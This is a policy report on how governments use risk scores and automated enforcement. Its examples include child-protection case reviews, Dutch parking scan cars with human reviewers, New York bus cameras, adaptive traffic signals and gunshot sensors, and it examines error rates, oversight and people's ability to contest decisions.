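New York City's Administration for Children's Services uses a risk score to choose which of its staff's investigations to review. It carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000. On the tenth day of each investigation, a model estimates how likely officials are to confirm physical or sexual abuse of a child in the family within the next two years. The unit reviews the cases with the highest estimates, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation.

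Reviewers look for missing documents and skipped steps, then ask the field office to fix them. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score, so investigators can't defer to it. A high score leads to a check of the agency's work, which is gentler on the family than a new investigation.

The score isn't fully hidden, because everyone in the unit knows that the unit reviews the riskiest cases. An investigator who gets a call from the unit can guess why, and may become more suspicious of the parents. Hiding the score also loses a benefit if investigators would have used it as well as the teams in Colorado did. The city publishes no results that show which effect is larger.

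The same agency uses another model to help distribute 100 housing vouchers. The model ranks families by their risk of needing a homeless shelter, and a service provider then assesses their needs. Here a high score can bring help, so families have reason to complain if their scores are too low.

### Housing benefit reviews in Britain

British councils review housing benefit claims that a national model at the Department for Work and Pensions flags as high risk. In June 2024 the Guardian reported, using figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that about two thirds of the claims flagged over three years were correct and that more than 200,000 people had been reviewed unnecessarily.

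To judge a false discovery rate of two thirds, a city needs to compare the model with random checks. A third of the model's flags are right, which is more than triple the hit rate of random checks if those would find mistakes in 10% of claims, but barely better if they would find them in 30%. The acceptable rate also depends on the burden on claimants. Two wrong flags for every right one may be tolerable if a review means sending in two payslips, but not if the council suspends the rent money while it waits for them.

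### Transparency, accountability, equity and speed

Amsterdam was the most transparent of these governments, since it released its code, its inputs and several versions of the model. But its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, is misleading. It lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer to almost every group. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it ended the project.

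Allegheny County publishes evaluations of its tool, but families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press story on the Pulitzer Center website. A parent can therefore read about average racial gaps but not learn whether a score affected the decision to send an investigator.

Accountability was clearest in Amsterdam, where one politician could end the pilot and had to explain the decision to the city council. It is weakest in the British reviews, where the local council asks for the documents and handles complaints, but a national department controls the model. A council officer who notices that the model keeps flagging students, for example, can clear each student but can't change the model.

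Amsterdam's most useful step on equity was to test its caseworkers for bias as well as its model. This let the city compare the model with real caseworkers instead of an unbiased ideal. Allegheny's before-and-after data allow a similar comparison. Rotterdam wrote code to check whether its model singled out particular groups, but the city confirmed that it never used the code.

There is no good evidence that any of these systems speeds up the work. Staff in Colorado did not spend significantly less time discussing families when they had a score. In Amsterdam the model increased the number of investigations, which can delay payments to people who need the money.

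### Whether people should be able to contest their selection

Governments usually treat selection for an investigation as a preliminary step, so people can appeal only against the decision that follows. According to Amsterdam's register entry, three employees would handle a flagged application before anyone decided on it. These checks protect an applicant from an unjustified refusal, but not from weeks without money or a home visit by an official.

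A full right of appeal against selection for investigation would cause problems of its own. Fraudsters could use it to learn what raises a risk score and gain time to hide evidence. In child protection, warning a violent parent could put a child in danger. In many cases, the investigation would clear an innocent person sooner than an appeal would.

These objections are weaker once the investigation is over. One of Smart Check's inputs was the number of addresses on file, so a model like it could repeatedly flag a woman who had moved four times to escape an abusive partner. If each investigation cleared her, she would never have a refusal to appeal. If the city told her afterwards that her addresses had raised the score, she could explain them and ask it not to count them again. A city could routinely tell benefit applicants what raised their scores. In child protection, it may sometimes have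 to withhold this information, for instance to protect the person who made the report.

A city can also make the early steps less intrusive. A request for one missing document needs little justification, but the city could require officials to record a reason other than the score before a home visit. The score alone is a poor reason to enter someone's home, especially when a third or more of its flags are wrong.

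Individual challenges would still not reveal that a model treats a whole group unfairly. A non-Dutch applicant in Amsterdam could not tell from one letter that the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. To find that out, investigators had to check thousands of cases, sorted by group. Advocacy groups and journalists therefore need a right to see the totals for each group.

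## Records of camera enforcement with human review

Many Dutch cities enforce parking payments with scan cars, which photograph the number plates of parked vehicles as they drive past. Software checks each plate for a payment or permit, and an official must approve any charge before it goes to the owner, so this would be a supervised tool on New York's scale. The result immediately changes what someone owes, unlike a risk score that leads to an investigation.

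The most detailed account is *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In late 2024 the authority sent questions to ten unnamed cities, and the nine that used scan cars for parking enforcement answered. It estimates that at least 40 Dutch cities use scan cars, making 250 to 375 million scans and issuing three to five million charges a year. The two largest cities in the study issued 55 and 80 charges per 100 residents a year.

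### From the street to the letter

Enforcement staff first decide where to drive, and in some cities planning software helps them. They go more often to areas where fewer drivers pay, such as busy shopping streets. As with building inspections, choosing areas by the number of past charges can be unfair, because staff find more violations wherever they check more often. Suppliers told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that their software also sets a minimum number of checks for each district, so that the city has recent figures for all of them.

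The driver of the scan car turns the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel, because they would otherwise photograph oncoming traffic. Software reads each plate and looks it up in the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments. If it finds a valid one, the system deletes the record. If not, it sends the photographs to a reviewer, who often also sees the plate's parking history and the colour and model of the car registered to it. The reviewer then clicks a button to issue the charge or drop the case.

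The owner gets a letter and can file an objection with the city, then appeal to an administrative court. Legally, the charge is a bill for unpaid parking tax. In 2025, a city could add up to €78.80 to it for its costs. Cities may not make a profit on these charges.

Six of the nine cities had outsourced the whole process, from checking cars to handling objections. Each city remains legally responsible, but a car owner's objection may go to the same company that issued the charge.

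### Remote, hybrid and on-site review

The nine cities organise the human review in three ways:

| Review model | Cities | What happens when the software finds no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fully remote | 4 | A reviewer decides from the photographs |
| Hybrid | 3 | A reviewer decides from the photographs, but sends an officer to the car if the case is unclear |
| Always on site | 2 | An officer goes to the car and decides there |

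These counts come from the study's main text, but its appendix lists five cities as fully remote and four as sending an officer in unclear cases. It also shows that all five remote cities had outsourced their parking checks, while three of the other four had kept them in-house. Nine cities are too few to show that outsourcing leads to remote review, but a city that outsources and wants site visits probably has to write them into the contract.

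Gemeente Den Haag's *Werkprotocol Fiscaal Handhaven* (2022) instructs staff in The Hague's hybrid system. It divides cases into those that clearly meet the conditions for a charge, those that don't clearly meet them, and exceptions that should not lead to a charge. For unclear cases, the city sends an officer on one of about 20 scooters to check whether the car meets all the conditions at that moment, so a driver who has since paid or left should not be charged.

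Visiting the site of every charge is expensive because scan cars are so fast. One supplier said its car could check 1,200 vehicles an hour. At the study's national rate of one charge per 75 scans, that would produce 16 charges an hour. If a visit takes five minutes including travel, an officer can make only 12 an hour, so each scan car would need more than one officer. Sending officers only to unclear cases costs much less, but it depends on reviewers noticing that a case is unclear.

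The study doesn't compare the share of wrongful charges under the three models. An officer beside the car has more information than someone looking at photographs, but nobody can calculate from these data how many mistakes the visits prevent.

### How 0.2% becomes 15%

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses rounded averages from the nine cities to show how a system can look almost faultless and still charge many people wrongly. For every 1,000 scans:

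- Charges: 11
- Objections: 2
- Successful objections: 1
- Wrongful charges that nobody contests, by assumption: 1
- Wrongful charges in total: 2

The example also assumes that the system catches every driver who hasn't paid. That leaves 991 cars that should not have been charged, the 989 that weren't and the two that were. The false positive rate is 2 ÷ 991, or 0.2%. But two of the 11 charges are wrong, so the false discovery rate is 2 ÷ 11, or 18%.

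The study gives the false discovery rate as 15% without explaining the difference. The figure probably comes from its national estimate of one charge per 75 scans, or about 13 per 1,000 instead of 11. Two wrongful charges out of 13.3 is 15%. The national totals give the same result, since 0.2% of 370 million scans is about 750,000 wrongful charges, or 15% of five million.

The assumption about uncontested charges matters more than this gap. If every wrongly charged owner objected and won, the false discovery rate would be 1 ÷ 11, or 9%. If three more wrongly charged owners paid without objecting, it would be 4 ÷ 11, or 36%. The study's firmer claim is that more than 10% of charges are wrongful, because about 10% are cancelled after an objection and some people with good grounds never object.

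A city could measure the error rate among uncontested charges, rather than assume it, by checking a random sample. For example, a city might issue 11,000 charges, of which owners contest 2,000 and overturn 1,000. If the city investigates 300 of the 9,000 uncontested charges and finds 30 wrong, it can estimate that about 900 uncontested charges are wrong. Adding the 1,000 overturned charges gives about 1,900 wrong charges out of 11,000, a false discovery rate of about 17%, not counting any objections that the city wrongly rejected. The city would have to look beyond the original photographs, for example by asking owners whether they were unloading.

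In all nine cities covered by DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), a person had reviewed the case before the charge went out. The plate readers are generally accurate. The wrongful charges are errors of the whole process, including the review, although the headline attributes them to the technology.

### What successful objections measure

The national estimates imply that about 60% of objections succeed, but the rate varies between cities. Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%, according to figures that the broadcaster NOS obtained and the magazine LINDA reported.

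These rates can't be used to rank the cities by accuracy. Amsterdam and The Hague both send officers to doubtful cases, yet Amsterdam upholds a far larger share of objections. One reason is that Amsterdam sometimes cancels a charge out of leniency even when the driver made the mistake, such as by paying for the wrong number plate. A city that rejects such objections will uphold a smaller share overall, even if it issues just as many charges in error.

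In Zwolle, the owner of two cars had a resident's permit but received charges of €81 on two consecutive days in September 2025. The charges were lawful because the court held that permit holders must activate the right plate themselves, according to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026). A more lenient city might have cancelled them. The number of cancelled charges is therefore an unreliable measure of a city's errors, since it can include lawful charges and omits mistaken ones that nobody objected to.

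The study also has no baseline for enforcement on foot. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that its data are too incomplete to compare wrongful charges with and without scan cars. It nevertheless concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of charges that are wrongful. The evidence better supports an increase in the number of wrongful charges. For example, at a constant error rate of 15%, 1,100 charges issued by officers on foot would include 165 wrongful ones, while 11,000 issued using scan cars would include 1,650.

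### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A reviewer in an office sees a few still photographs taken from a moving car. An officer on foot can walk around the vehicle, see someone carrying boxes out of it, or talk to a driver who is waiting for a passenger. This difference is a particular problem for disabled drivers, whose parking card is a piece of paper behind the windscreen. Because the card belongs to a person rather than a car, the register doesn't automatically link it to a number plate. If the photographs don't show the card, the reviewer may see only a car without paid parking.

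Some cases require fine distinctions even when the photograph is clear. In The Hague, parking tax is due for an electric car at certain marked charging points if it is plugged in. If it isn't, the driver has committed a traffic offence instead, and a court would cancel the tax charge. The reviewer therefore has to find out whether the car is plugged in.

Reviewers also work quickly. Employers set no time limit, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that reviewers check tens of images a minute. At 20 a minute, they spend three seconds on each image. The data protection authority suggests that automation bias further weakens the review. This fits the laboratory experiments, but the authority did not test the reviewers.

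More time would help with only some of these mistakes:

| Cause of the wrongful charge | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A dent makes the software misread the plate | Comparing the photograph with the registered colour and model |
| The driver is loading or unloading | An officer at the car |
| The photographs don't show a disabled parking card | An officer at the car |
| The city failed to save a permit holder's new plate | The permit application, or a call to the owner |
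| The payment records were temporarily unavailable | Another check of the register later |

In the last two cases, a reviewer could study the photograph carefully and still approve the charge. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacystatement Inzet scanauto* (2025) says that the city takes no automated decisions because a person always assesses whether a charge is due. If that review is meaningful, it may keep the system outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't give the reviewer the facts missing from the photograph. China's checks on camera evidence have the same limitation.

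### How one mistake becomes nine charges

A Dutch resident told the city about a new number plate, but the city didn't save the change properly. Scan cars kept recording the resident's car as having no permit, and in a short time the resident received nine wrongful charges and a wheel clamp.

A ticket under the windscreen wiper would have alerted the owner the same day. A letter may take several days, during which the scan car can pass again and the reviewer can approve another charge. The owner then has to object to each one. A driver's own mistake can lead to repeated charges in the same way, as the Zwolle case shows.

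Digital post can delay the discovery further. If a resident has chosen digital post, some cities send charges only to MijnOverheid, the government's online mailbox. NOS found that people who received charges only digitally were twice as likely to get a payment reminder. The national ombudsman has called on cities to always send parking charges on paper.

Payment deadlines leave little time to sort this out. The cities that reported a deadline allowed between 14 and 30 days, and the two largest allowed the least, 14 and 17 days. Drivers have eight weeks to pay an ordinary traffic fine. The 14-day legal minimum for tax charges comes from a law that parliament debated in 1989, when members expected such charges to concern mainly businesses.

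In one of the large cities, a car can be clamped if its owner has more than five unpaid charges. The owner then has 24 hours to pay all the charges plus €158 for the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. Otherwise the city tows the car, which costs another €461. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that an owner who gets several charges in one day could owe €1,000 within three weeks, even if the charges were wrong.

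### Stopping the charges from piling up

Some cities use a circuit breaker, an automatic limit that stops further charges or alerts staff. These limits differ greatly in how much they protect people. The table is for a car that stays in one place for 14 days without a valid permit on record, assuming a scan car passes every day and staff don't otherwise intervene. The costs exclude the unpaid parking tax.

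| The city's limit | Most charges in 14 days | Cost at €78.80 each |
|---|---|---|
| Three charges in two weeks, then an investigation | 3 | €236 |
| One charge, then none for three days, then one a day while staff contact the owner | 11 | €867 |
| One charge a day | 14 | €1,103 |
| One a day in the same place and five a day overall | 14 | €1,103 |

The city in the last row also alerts staff when a permit holder receives three charges in a week. Owners without a permit don't get that protection, and could receive 15 charges in less than three days if they move the car around. A fifth city requires staff to follow a set procedure from the third charge. Three cities had no automatic limit, and the remaining city relied on a "human measure" that it did not define.

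A low limit costs the city little when the owner is innocent, because the later charges would have been wrong too, but it lets a persistent non-payer park more cheaply. A city can reduce that problem by contacting the owner after the third charge and lifting the limit once it has ruled out a mistake.

A city can guard against computer failures with a "night run", a second check of the register before the charge becomes final. If a payment system was down when the scan car passed, the record may have appeared by then. This is probably the cheapest remedy, since it needs no staff time for each car. But it can't help when the city never recorded a permit or when someone was unloading a van.

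Suspending payment during an objection protects people whom the other checks have missed. Only two of the nine cities did this in January 2025, although a few more introduced it later that year. The main drawback is delay, because people with weak cases can also object to postpone payment. For a charge of about €80, that delay seems acceptable when more than half of objections succeed.

More informative letters would make it easier for owners to object. None of the nine cities mentioned the scan car in its letters, and only one told people that they could ask for the photographs. An owner who sees the photograph can spot a misread plate. The authority recommends that letters explain where and when the camera recorded the car, why the city concluded that the owner hadn't paid, and what part a person played in the decision.

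### Who makes the cities improve

The data protection authority asked these cities about their scan cars in December 2024. A year later, five of the nine still hadn't entered them in the national algorithm register. The authority told every city with scan cars to register them and announced a check for 1 July 2026, but it does not appear to have published the result.

The Municipality of Apeldoorn's register entry *Scan car* (2026) describes the system, lists it under "other algorithms" and gives a contact page. The data protection authority, however, considers scan cars "impactful" algorithms under the register's own definition, because they can lead to a charge.

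Only one of the nine cities said it had carried out both an internal and an external audit. Such checks become more important as cities give scan cars new tasks. In September 2025, Rotterdam began a trial to detect cars parked on pavements. Drivers who park there get a traffic fine from a national agency instead of a tax charge from the city. Another city considered using scan cars to find broken street lights, but the cameras would have had to point upwards and might have filmed people in their flats.

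In *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* (2026), the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, answered a member of parliament's questions about the study. Heerma said wrongful charges were primarily a local matter and declined to call cities to account, because they set and enforce parking taxes under their own powers. Heerma also said the ministry didn't know which cities used scan cars.

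When asked whether such a high error rate made prior human review necessary, Heerma replied that the cities in the study already had it, and that human review therefore doesn't prevent every mistake. This is a fair argument against a rule that requires only some human review, but a weaker one against setting standards for the review, such as a site visit in doubtful cases or a limit on repeated charges.

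Heerma also pointed out that people get their money back if their objection succeeds. A refund doesn't help owners who never object or who can't afford to pay while they wait for a decision. City councils and courts can still intervene, but a court normally hears one owner's case at a time.

### New York's bus cameras

Cameras on New York's buses record vehicles that block bus lanes or stops or double-park. By June 2026 the programme covered 62 routes and more than 1,900 buses, according to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) in *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026). The MTA, which runs the buses, sends the video, photographs, plate, place and time to the city's transport department, where employees review them. These employees have more evidence than Dutch reviewers, because a video can show whether a car is moving.

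Even so, drivers received about 3,800 mistaken tickets in 2024. About 3,000 were issued during the 60-day warning period for new enforcement zones, when drivers weren't supposed to be fined. About 800 more resulted from a "programming error" by the supplier, Hayden AI, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026) puts the number of tickets for legally parked vehicles at more than 870.

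Hayden AI said the problem was a configuration issue unrelated to the AI. The software had apparently recognised the cars correctly but applied the wrong parking rule to their locations, so a more accurate plate reader would not have prevented the error.

The reviewers had at least some of the evidence. One driver told NBC New York that the picture clearly showed the car parked before the line where the bus lane began. The transport department told the station that a person reviews every violation its automated cameras record, more than 40,000 a day including those from speed and red-light cameras. The department would not say how many reviewers it had or how they had missed the mistakes. If each review took one minute, the city would need about 83 people working eight hours every day.

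Software could have prevented the tickets from the warning period without human judgement by blocking any ticket dated before fines began on that route. This would have left reviewers more time for unclear cases. A map of legal parking spaces could also have prevented tickets to legally parked vehicles, provided that someone had checked the map against the signs on the street.

Repeated tickets were a problem here too. Several buses could report the same car on one day, and one legally parked driver received ten tickets, according to heise online's *Public transport AI in New York incorrectly shows hundreds of parking violations*. New York's fines also rise with each violation within 12 months, from $50 to $250 in steps of $50, according to City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*. Ten tickets would cost $2,000 on this scale, compared with $500 if every fine were $50. A circuit breaker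 is even more necessary when repeat offenders are fined more heavily, because repeated mistakes look like repeat offences.

The MTA said it had cancelled or was cancelling all the mistaken tickets and refunding any payments. Once an agency finds a cause shared by several errors, it can correct every affected case without waiting for objections. Dutch cities can do this too. A news report listed in the data protection authority's study describes refunds to thousands of people in Noordwijk.

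New York's reviewers and software stop some tickets. reports.jehiah.cz's *MTA Rejected Bus Camera Violations* lists reasons for rejection that include unclear images, emergency vehicles, and commercial vehicles that stop for less than 20 minutes. But the city can't tell from the number of rejected tickets how many wrongful ones got through, or calculate an error rate from the 3,800 known mistakes. To estimate that rate, it would need to recheck a random sample of the tickets it issued.

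Similar mistakes occurred in California, where the Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District sent $110 tickets to some drivers who had parked legally, away from a bus stop. That agency also said staff reviewed the cases.

### Safer streets and who pays for them

Cameras can enforce rules on a scale that officers can't match. By December 2024 they accounted for 93% of New York's tickets for blocking bus lanes and stops, according to Streetsblog NYC's *ACE in the Hole* (2025). Bus passengers benefit if the cameras keep lanes clear, but the system also produces some wrongful fines.

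The MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, Jan 9* reports that buses on routes with cameras became 5% faster on average, collisions fell by 20%, and vehicles blocked bus stops 40% less often. These are the operator's own figures, and the announcement doesn't compare the routes with similar ones that had no cameras. The MTA also credits new bus lanes and street improvements for some of the faster journeys. The cameras probably helped, but the figures can't show how much.

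The records also do not show which neighbourhoods or income groups pay the fines. A $250 fine is a much heavier penalty for a low-paid delivery driver than for a wealthy commuter. The MTA reports that about 10% of violators receive more than one ticket and takes this as a sign that the fines deter people. Some drivers may have learned to keep out of bus lanes, but others may not have passed another camera.

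Speed cameras raise the same questions, which reviewing individual tickets can't answer. Suppose a city places 30 cameras on fast roads in its poorer districts and 10 elsewhere, and each camera produces 1,000 correct fines a month. Three quarters of the fines come from the poorer districts, and if most of the fined drivers live near the cameras, residents of those districts pay most of the money. Those districts may also have had the most crashes, so removing the cameras could leave their residents less safe. To judge the programme, the city would have to compare crashes on these roads with crashes on similar roads without cameras, and publish the fines by drivers' home neighbourhoods. It could then consider redesigning the roads to slow traffic or lowering fines for people on low incomes.

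## Field trials of automatic traffic signals and gunshot sensors

Adaptive traffic signals and gunshot sensors are among the strongest candidates for automatic action because a signal has to change within seconds and a person with a gunshot wound needs help within minutes. By contrast, a city can delay a parking charge while someone checks the photograph. Neither signals nor sensors issue decisions about named people, but a signal makes some people wait so that others can move, and a gunshot alert sends armed police to a place.

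### How an adaptive signal chooses the next green

Ordinary signals repeat a fixed plan or hold a green light while a detector still registers cars. Adaptive signals also predict what traffic is about to arrive. Only 4% to 5% of American signals are adaptive, according to an engineer quoted in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* The article puts the initial cost of the most common adaptive systems at tens of thousands of dollars per intersection.

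Cities have used adaptive signals for decades. Surtrac, a more recent system from Carnegie Mellon University, began running nine intersections in Pittsburgh in 2012. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, describe how it works:

1. Cameras at the stop line and further up the road detect queues and approaching cars.
2. Software at each intersection groups the cars into clusters and predicts when each cluster will arrive over the next two minutes. Neighbouring intersections send forecasts of the cars they are about to release.
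3. The software searches for the order of clusters that causes the least total delay to vehicles.
4. It sends the first part of that schedule to the signal, and the expected departures to its neighbours.
5. It repeats the process as often as once a second.

Suppose three cars are waiting on a side street and 12 more will arrive together on the main road in four seconds. Letting the three cars go first takes ten seconds, so the other 12 wait six seconds each, a total of 72 seconds. If the 12 go first and take 15 seconds to pass, the three cars wait 19 seconds each, a total of 57, so the software lets the main road go first. With five cars on the side street, their total wait would be 95 seconds, so the side street would go first.

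### Supervision without approving each change

If nine intersections each update their schedule once a second, they produce 540 schedules a minute. Surtrac sometimes has less than half a second to decide whether to extend a green light. Nobody could review these choices as they happen, so people have to set limits beforehand and step in when something goes wrong.

In Pittsburgh, the existing signal controller enforced the shortest and longest green times and the safe changeover between directions, regardless of the commands Surtrac sent. Cities can protect pedestrians with the same kind of limit. In Boston, a 45-foot crossing gets at least 20 seconds however many cars are waiting, according to the city's former chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*.

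If a Surtrac intersection loses contact with a neighbour, it estimates the missing traffic from recent flows. If a schedule arrives late or the sensors fail for a long time, it uses default green times. The old settings stay in the controller, so engineers can easily restore them. Staff can also interrupt New York's midtown signals, which is why the city calls that system "monitored".

Staff need alarms to know when to intervene. Boston found broken vehicle detectors and wrongly configured signal plans only because it was looking for better timings. An adaptive signal with a broken detector might keep skipping a street where cars are waiting. A city could set an alarm for any street that has gone unusually long without a green light, and for any detector that registers no cars at rush hour.

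### What the Pittsburgh trial measured

Smith and colleagues, who developed Surtrac, tested it by driving 12 busy routes through the nine intersections and recording the trips with GPS. They made 13 sets of drives under the old signals in March 2012 and 13 under Surtrac in June. Average travel time fell by 26% and waiting time by 41%. They also reported a 21% fall in emissions, which they calculated from estimated fuel use.

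Lighter traffic can't explain these large improvements, because traffic was about 5% heavier in June. But 13 sets of drives in each month are a small sample, and the result depends partly on how bad the old signals were. One of the nine intersections had a single fixed plan that took no account of neighbouring intersections. In *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* (Barlow, Smith and colleagues, 2014), the developers later reported similar gains at nine more intersections.

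Switching the system on and off along the same streets is a better test. On a Pittsburgh corridor of 23 intersections, cars stopped less often with Surtrac on. Speeds mostly improved too, but traffic on one of the two main streets was slower at midday.

A city should also compare an adaptive system with a well-timed ordinary one. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) made this comparison in a simulation of one urban network. Signals that hold a green light while cars are present did better or worse than the original fixed plan depending on the maximum green time the researcher allowed. A shorter fixed plan removed much of the responsive signals' apparent advantage. A city that replaces a ten-year-old plan with an expensive adaptive system may therefore credit the software with gains an engineer could have achieved by retiming the old signals.

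### Google's suggestions in Boston

Google's Green Light is decision support, although people often discuss it alongside adaptive signals. It works out an intersection's current timing from the movements of phones using Google Maps, then suggests a change, such as moving five seconds of green from one direction to another. An engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The changes can be as small as the ones in Boston, which added seven seconds of green at one signal and three at another nearby, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025).

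Google Research's *Green Light* advertises a potential reduction of up to 30% in stops and 10% in greenhouse gas emissions. The 30% figure is an upper limit based on early data from coordinated intersections, and the 10% figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle.

Boston's results are more informative. The city evaluated its changes with the traffic data company INRIX. *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, published by the City of Boston, reports 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer stops on average in the second phase of the pilot. Franklin-Hodge later gave a similar average of 13% for more than a quarter of the city's 900 signals, but added that engineers had reversed the changes at about a third of locations because traffic didn't improve or got worse.

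It is unclear whether the 13% includes those locations. If it covers only the changes that Boston kept, and the rest made no overall difference, the average suggestion cut delay by about 9%. Google's tool also looks for places with unusual delays, and some of these would have improved anyway, for example when nearby roadworks ended.

A city could separate these effects by approving a batch of suggestions, then introducing a random half immediately and the rest three months later. Vancouver has time to try this because its Green Light pilot runs from July 2026 to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

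Engineers' approval is useful here because they have information that the software lacks. Green Light infers the signal sequence from how vehicles move and sometimes gets it wrong at complicated intersections. It might also propose a longer cycle beside a railway station, where most people are on foot. An engineer has days to notice these problems, because the new timing will stay in place for weeks or months.

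### Larger claims from China

In Hangzhou, Alibaba's City Brain changes traffic lights automatically. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that the system controlled 128 intersections and raised average speeds by 15.3%. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* also gives a figure of 15.3%, but for an improvement in the "fluidity" of traffic, in a passage about signals at expressway entrances that readjust every two minutes. Shine reports that an early test raised speeds by about 3% on average and 11% at best.

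None of these reports describes a comparison with similar roads that City Brain didn't control. The city also said it had fallen from among China's three most congested cities to 48th place, according to China Services Info's *Tech savvy Hangzhou tries out new City Brain*. But a city can drop in this ranking because traffic got worse elsewhere or because it opened a metro line. City Brain may well have helped, but these figures can't show by how much.

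Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that average speeds near a hospital rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h. The AI had identified the hospital's full car park as the main cause of congestion, but the city's remedy was a lane that can change direction, so cities that buy only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* that controlling traffic signals using big data could cut trip times in China's 100 most congested cities by 11% in peak hours and 8% at other times. These estimates come from simulations, according to Electropages' *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025).

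Measured gains can be smaller. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) covers methods that choose the next green by comparing the traffic waiting on each side of an intersection. It cites a test at one intersection in Jerusalem that cut travel times by about 4% compared with the earlier fixed timing. According to the review, large, long field trials are still rare. A city with badly timed signals can expect some benefit, but the evidence is not strong enough to promise a particular percentage.

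### Whose waiting time counts

All the test drives in the first Surtrac trial were by car. Even for drivers, four of the 12 routes did worse on at least one measure in both rush hours and in the evening. Smith and colleagues suggest that the old morning plan had unduly favoured some of these routes, so the change may have been fair, but drivers on them still had longer or more interrupted trips.

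Giving a main road more green time can make pedestrians wait longer. At a hypothetical crossing, people on foot cross the main road while the side street has a green light, and each road gets 30 seconds of green in a 60-second cycle. If the city raises the main road's green time to 60 seconds and leaves the side street's at 30, the cycle lasts 90 seconds and the longest wait to cross the main road rises from 30 to 60 seconds.

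Someone who arrives at a random moment during the new cycle has a two-thirds chance of finding the main road's crossing signal red, and then waits 30 seconds on average. The average wait for everyone who uses that crossing is therefore 20 seconds. The same calculation for each group, ignoring queues and changeover times, gives these results:

| Group | Number per hour | Average wait before | Average wait after | Total wait before | Total wait after |
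|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on the main road | 1,200 | 7.5 s | 5 s | 9,000 s | 6,000 s |
| Cars on the side street | 100 | 7.5 s | 20 s | 750 s | 2,000 s |
| Pedestrians | 300 | 7.5 s | 20 s | 2,250 s | 6,000 s |

Total vehicle delay falls by 18%, from 9,750 seconds to 8,000, which the city could truthfully announce as a success. But with one person in each car, total waiting time for drivers and pedestrians combined rises from 12,000 seconds to 14,000. The average pedestrian wait nearly triples, and some pedestrians may start crossing on red.

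The longer cycle could still be the better choice. If 30 of the vehicles on the main road were buses with 50 people in each, it would save more waiting time than it added. Software can do this calculation for any set of weights, but someone has to decide whether to count vehicles or people, and whether a minute in the rain should count for more than a minute in a car.

### Choosing and challenging the objective

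Franklin-Hodge argues that these trade-offs reflect human values and that a smarter AI could not "solve" them. That is a good reason for elected councillors to choose the objective, since they answer to pedestrians and bus passengers as well as drivers. Councillors shouldn't set individual signals, though, because they lack the time and training and would probably hear most from neighbourhoods that are good at complaining. A council could vote on a few rules, such as counting people instead of vehicles and never making a pedestrian wait more than 60 seconds, and leave engineers to apply them.

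Residents have no individual decision to appeal, so they need a way to object together. A city could publish average and longest waits for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians at each busy intersection, before and after a change. It could also require engineers to measure the waits again and report to a public meeting if a set number of residents sign a petition. Anyone can time a red light with a phone, so a long wait is easy to prove, unlike a disputed risk score.

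Residents also need to know what the signals record about them, because a signal may track people even if it makes no decisions about individuals. Some Dutch signals can receive a road user's location, speed and intended turn from a phone app. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned the transport minister in *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens* (2024) that such data could reveal people's movements. It had recently asked one city what personal data its signals collected, why the city needed the data and who was responsible, and the city couldn't answer properly.

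### From a loud noise to a police patrol

Gunshot detection starts with microphones on roofs and poles. In New York's ShotSpotter system, software classifies a noise, and then an employee of the vendor listens to the recording and examines the sound wave. Staff are supposed to finish this review within 60 seconds, and they dismiss most noises. If the reviewer thinks the noise was gunfire, the police get an alert on their phones and go to the location.

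The system therefore has a human reviewer, but one who works for the vendor and can't see the street. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* checked what officers found when they arrived. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts:

| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, with no evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
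| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

Over the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. Chicago's inspector general similarly found evidence of a gun-related offence after 9.1% of about 50,000 alerts, according to SafeGrowth (2022).

Some of the other alerts may also have been real gunfire, since someone can fire into the air, pick up the cartridge cases and leave. The police also told the auditors that later investigation could confirm more shootings, but they didn't track this. For June 2023, the false discovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire, to 87%, if none was.

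New York's contract hid this uncertainty because it measured only missed shootings. It calculated performance as:

alerts ÷ (alerts + undetected shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

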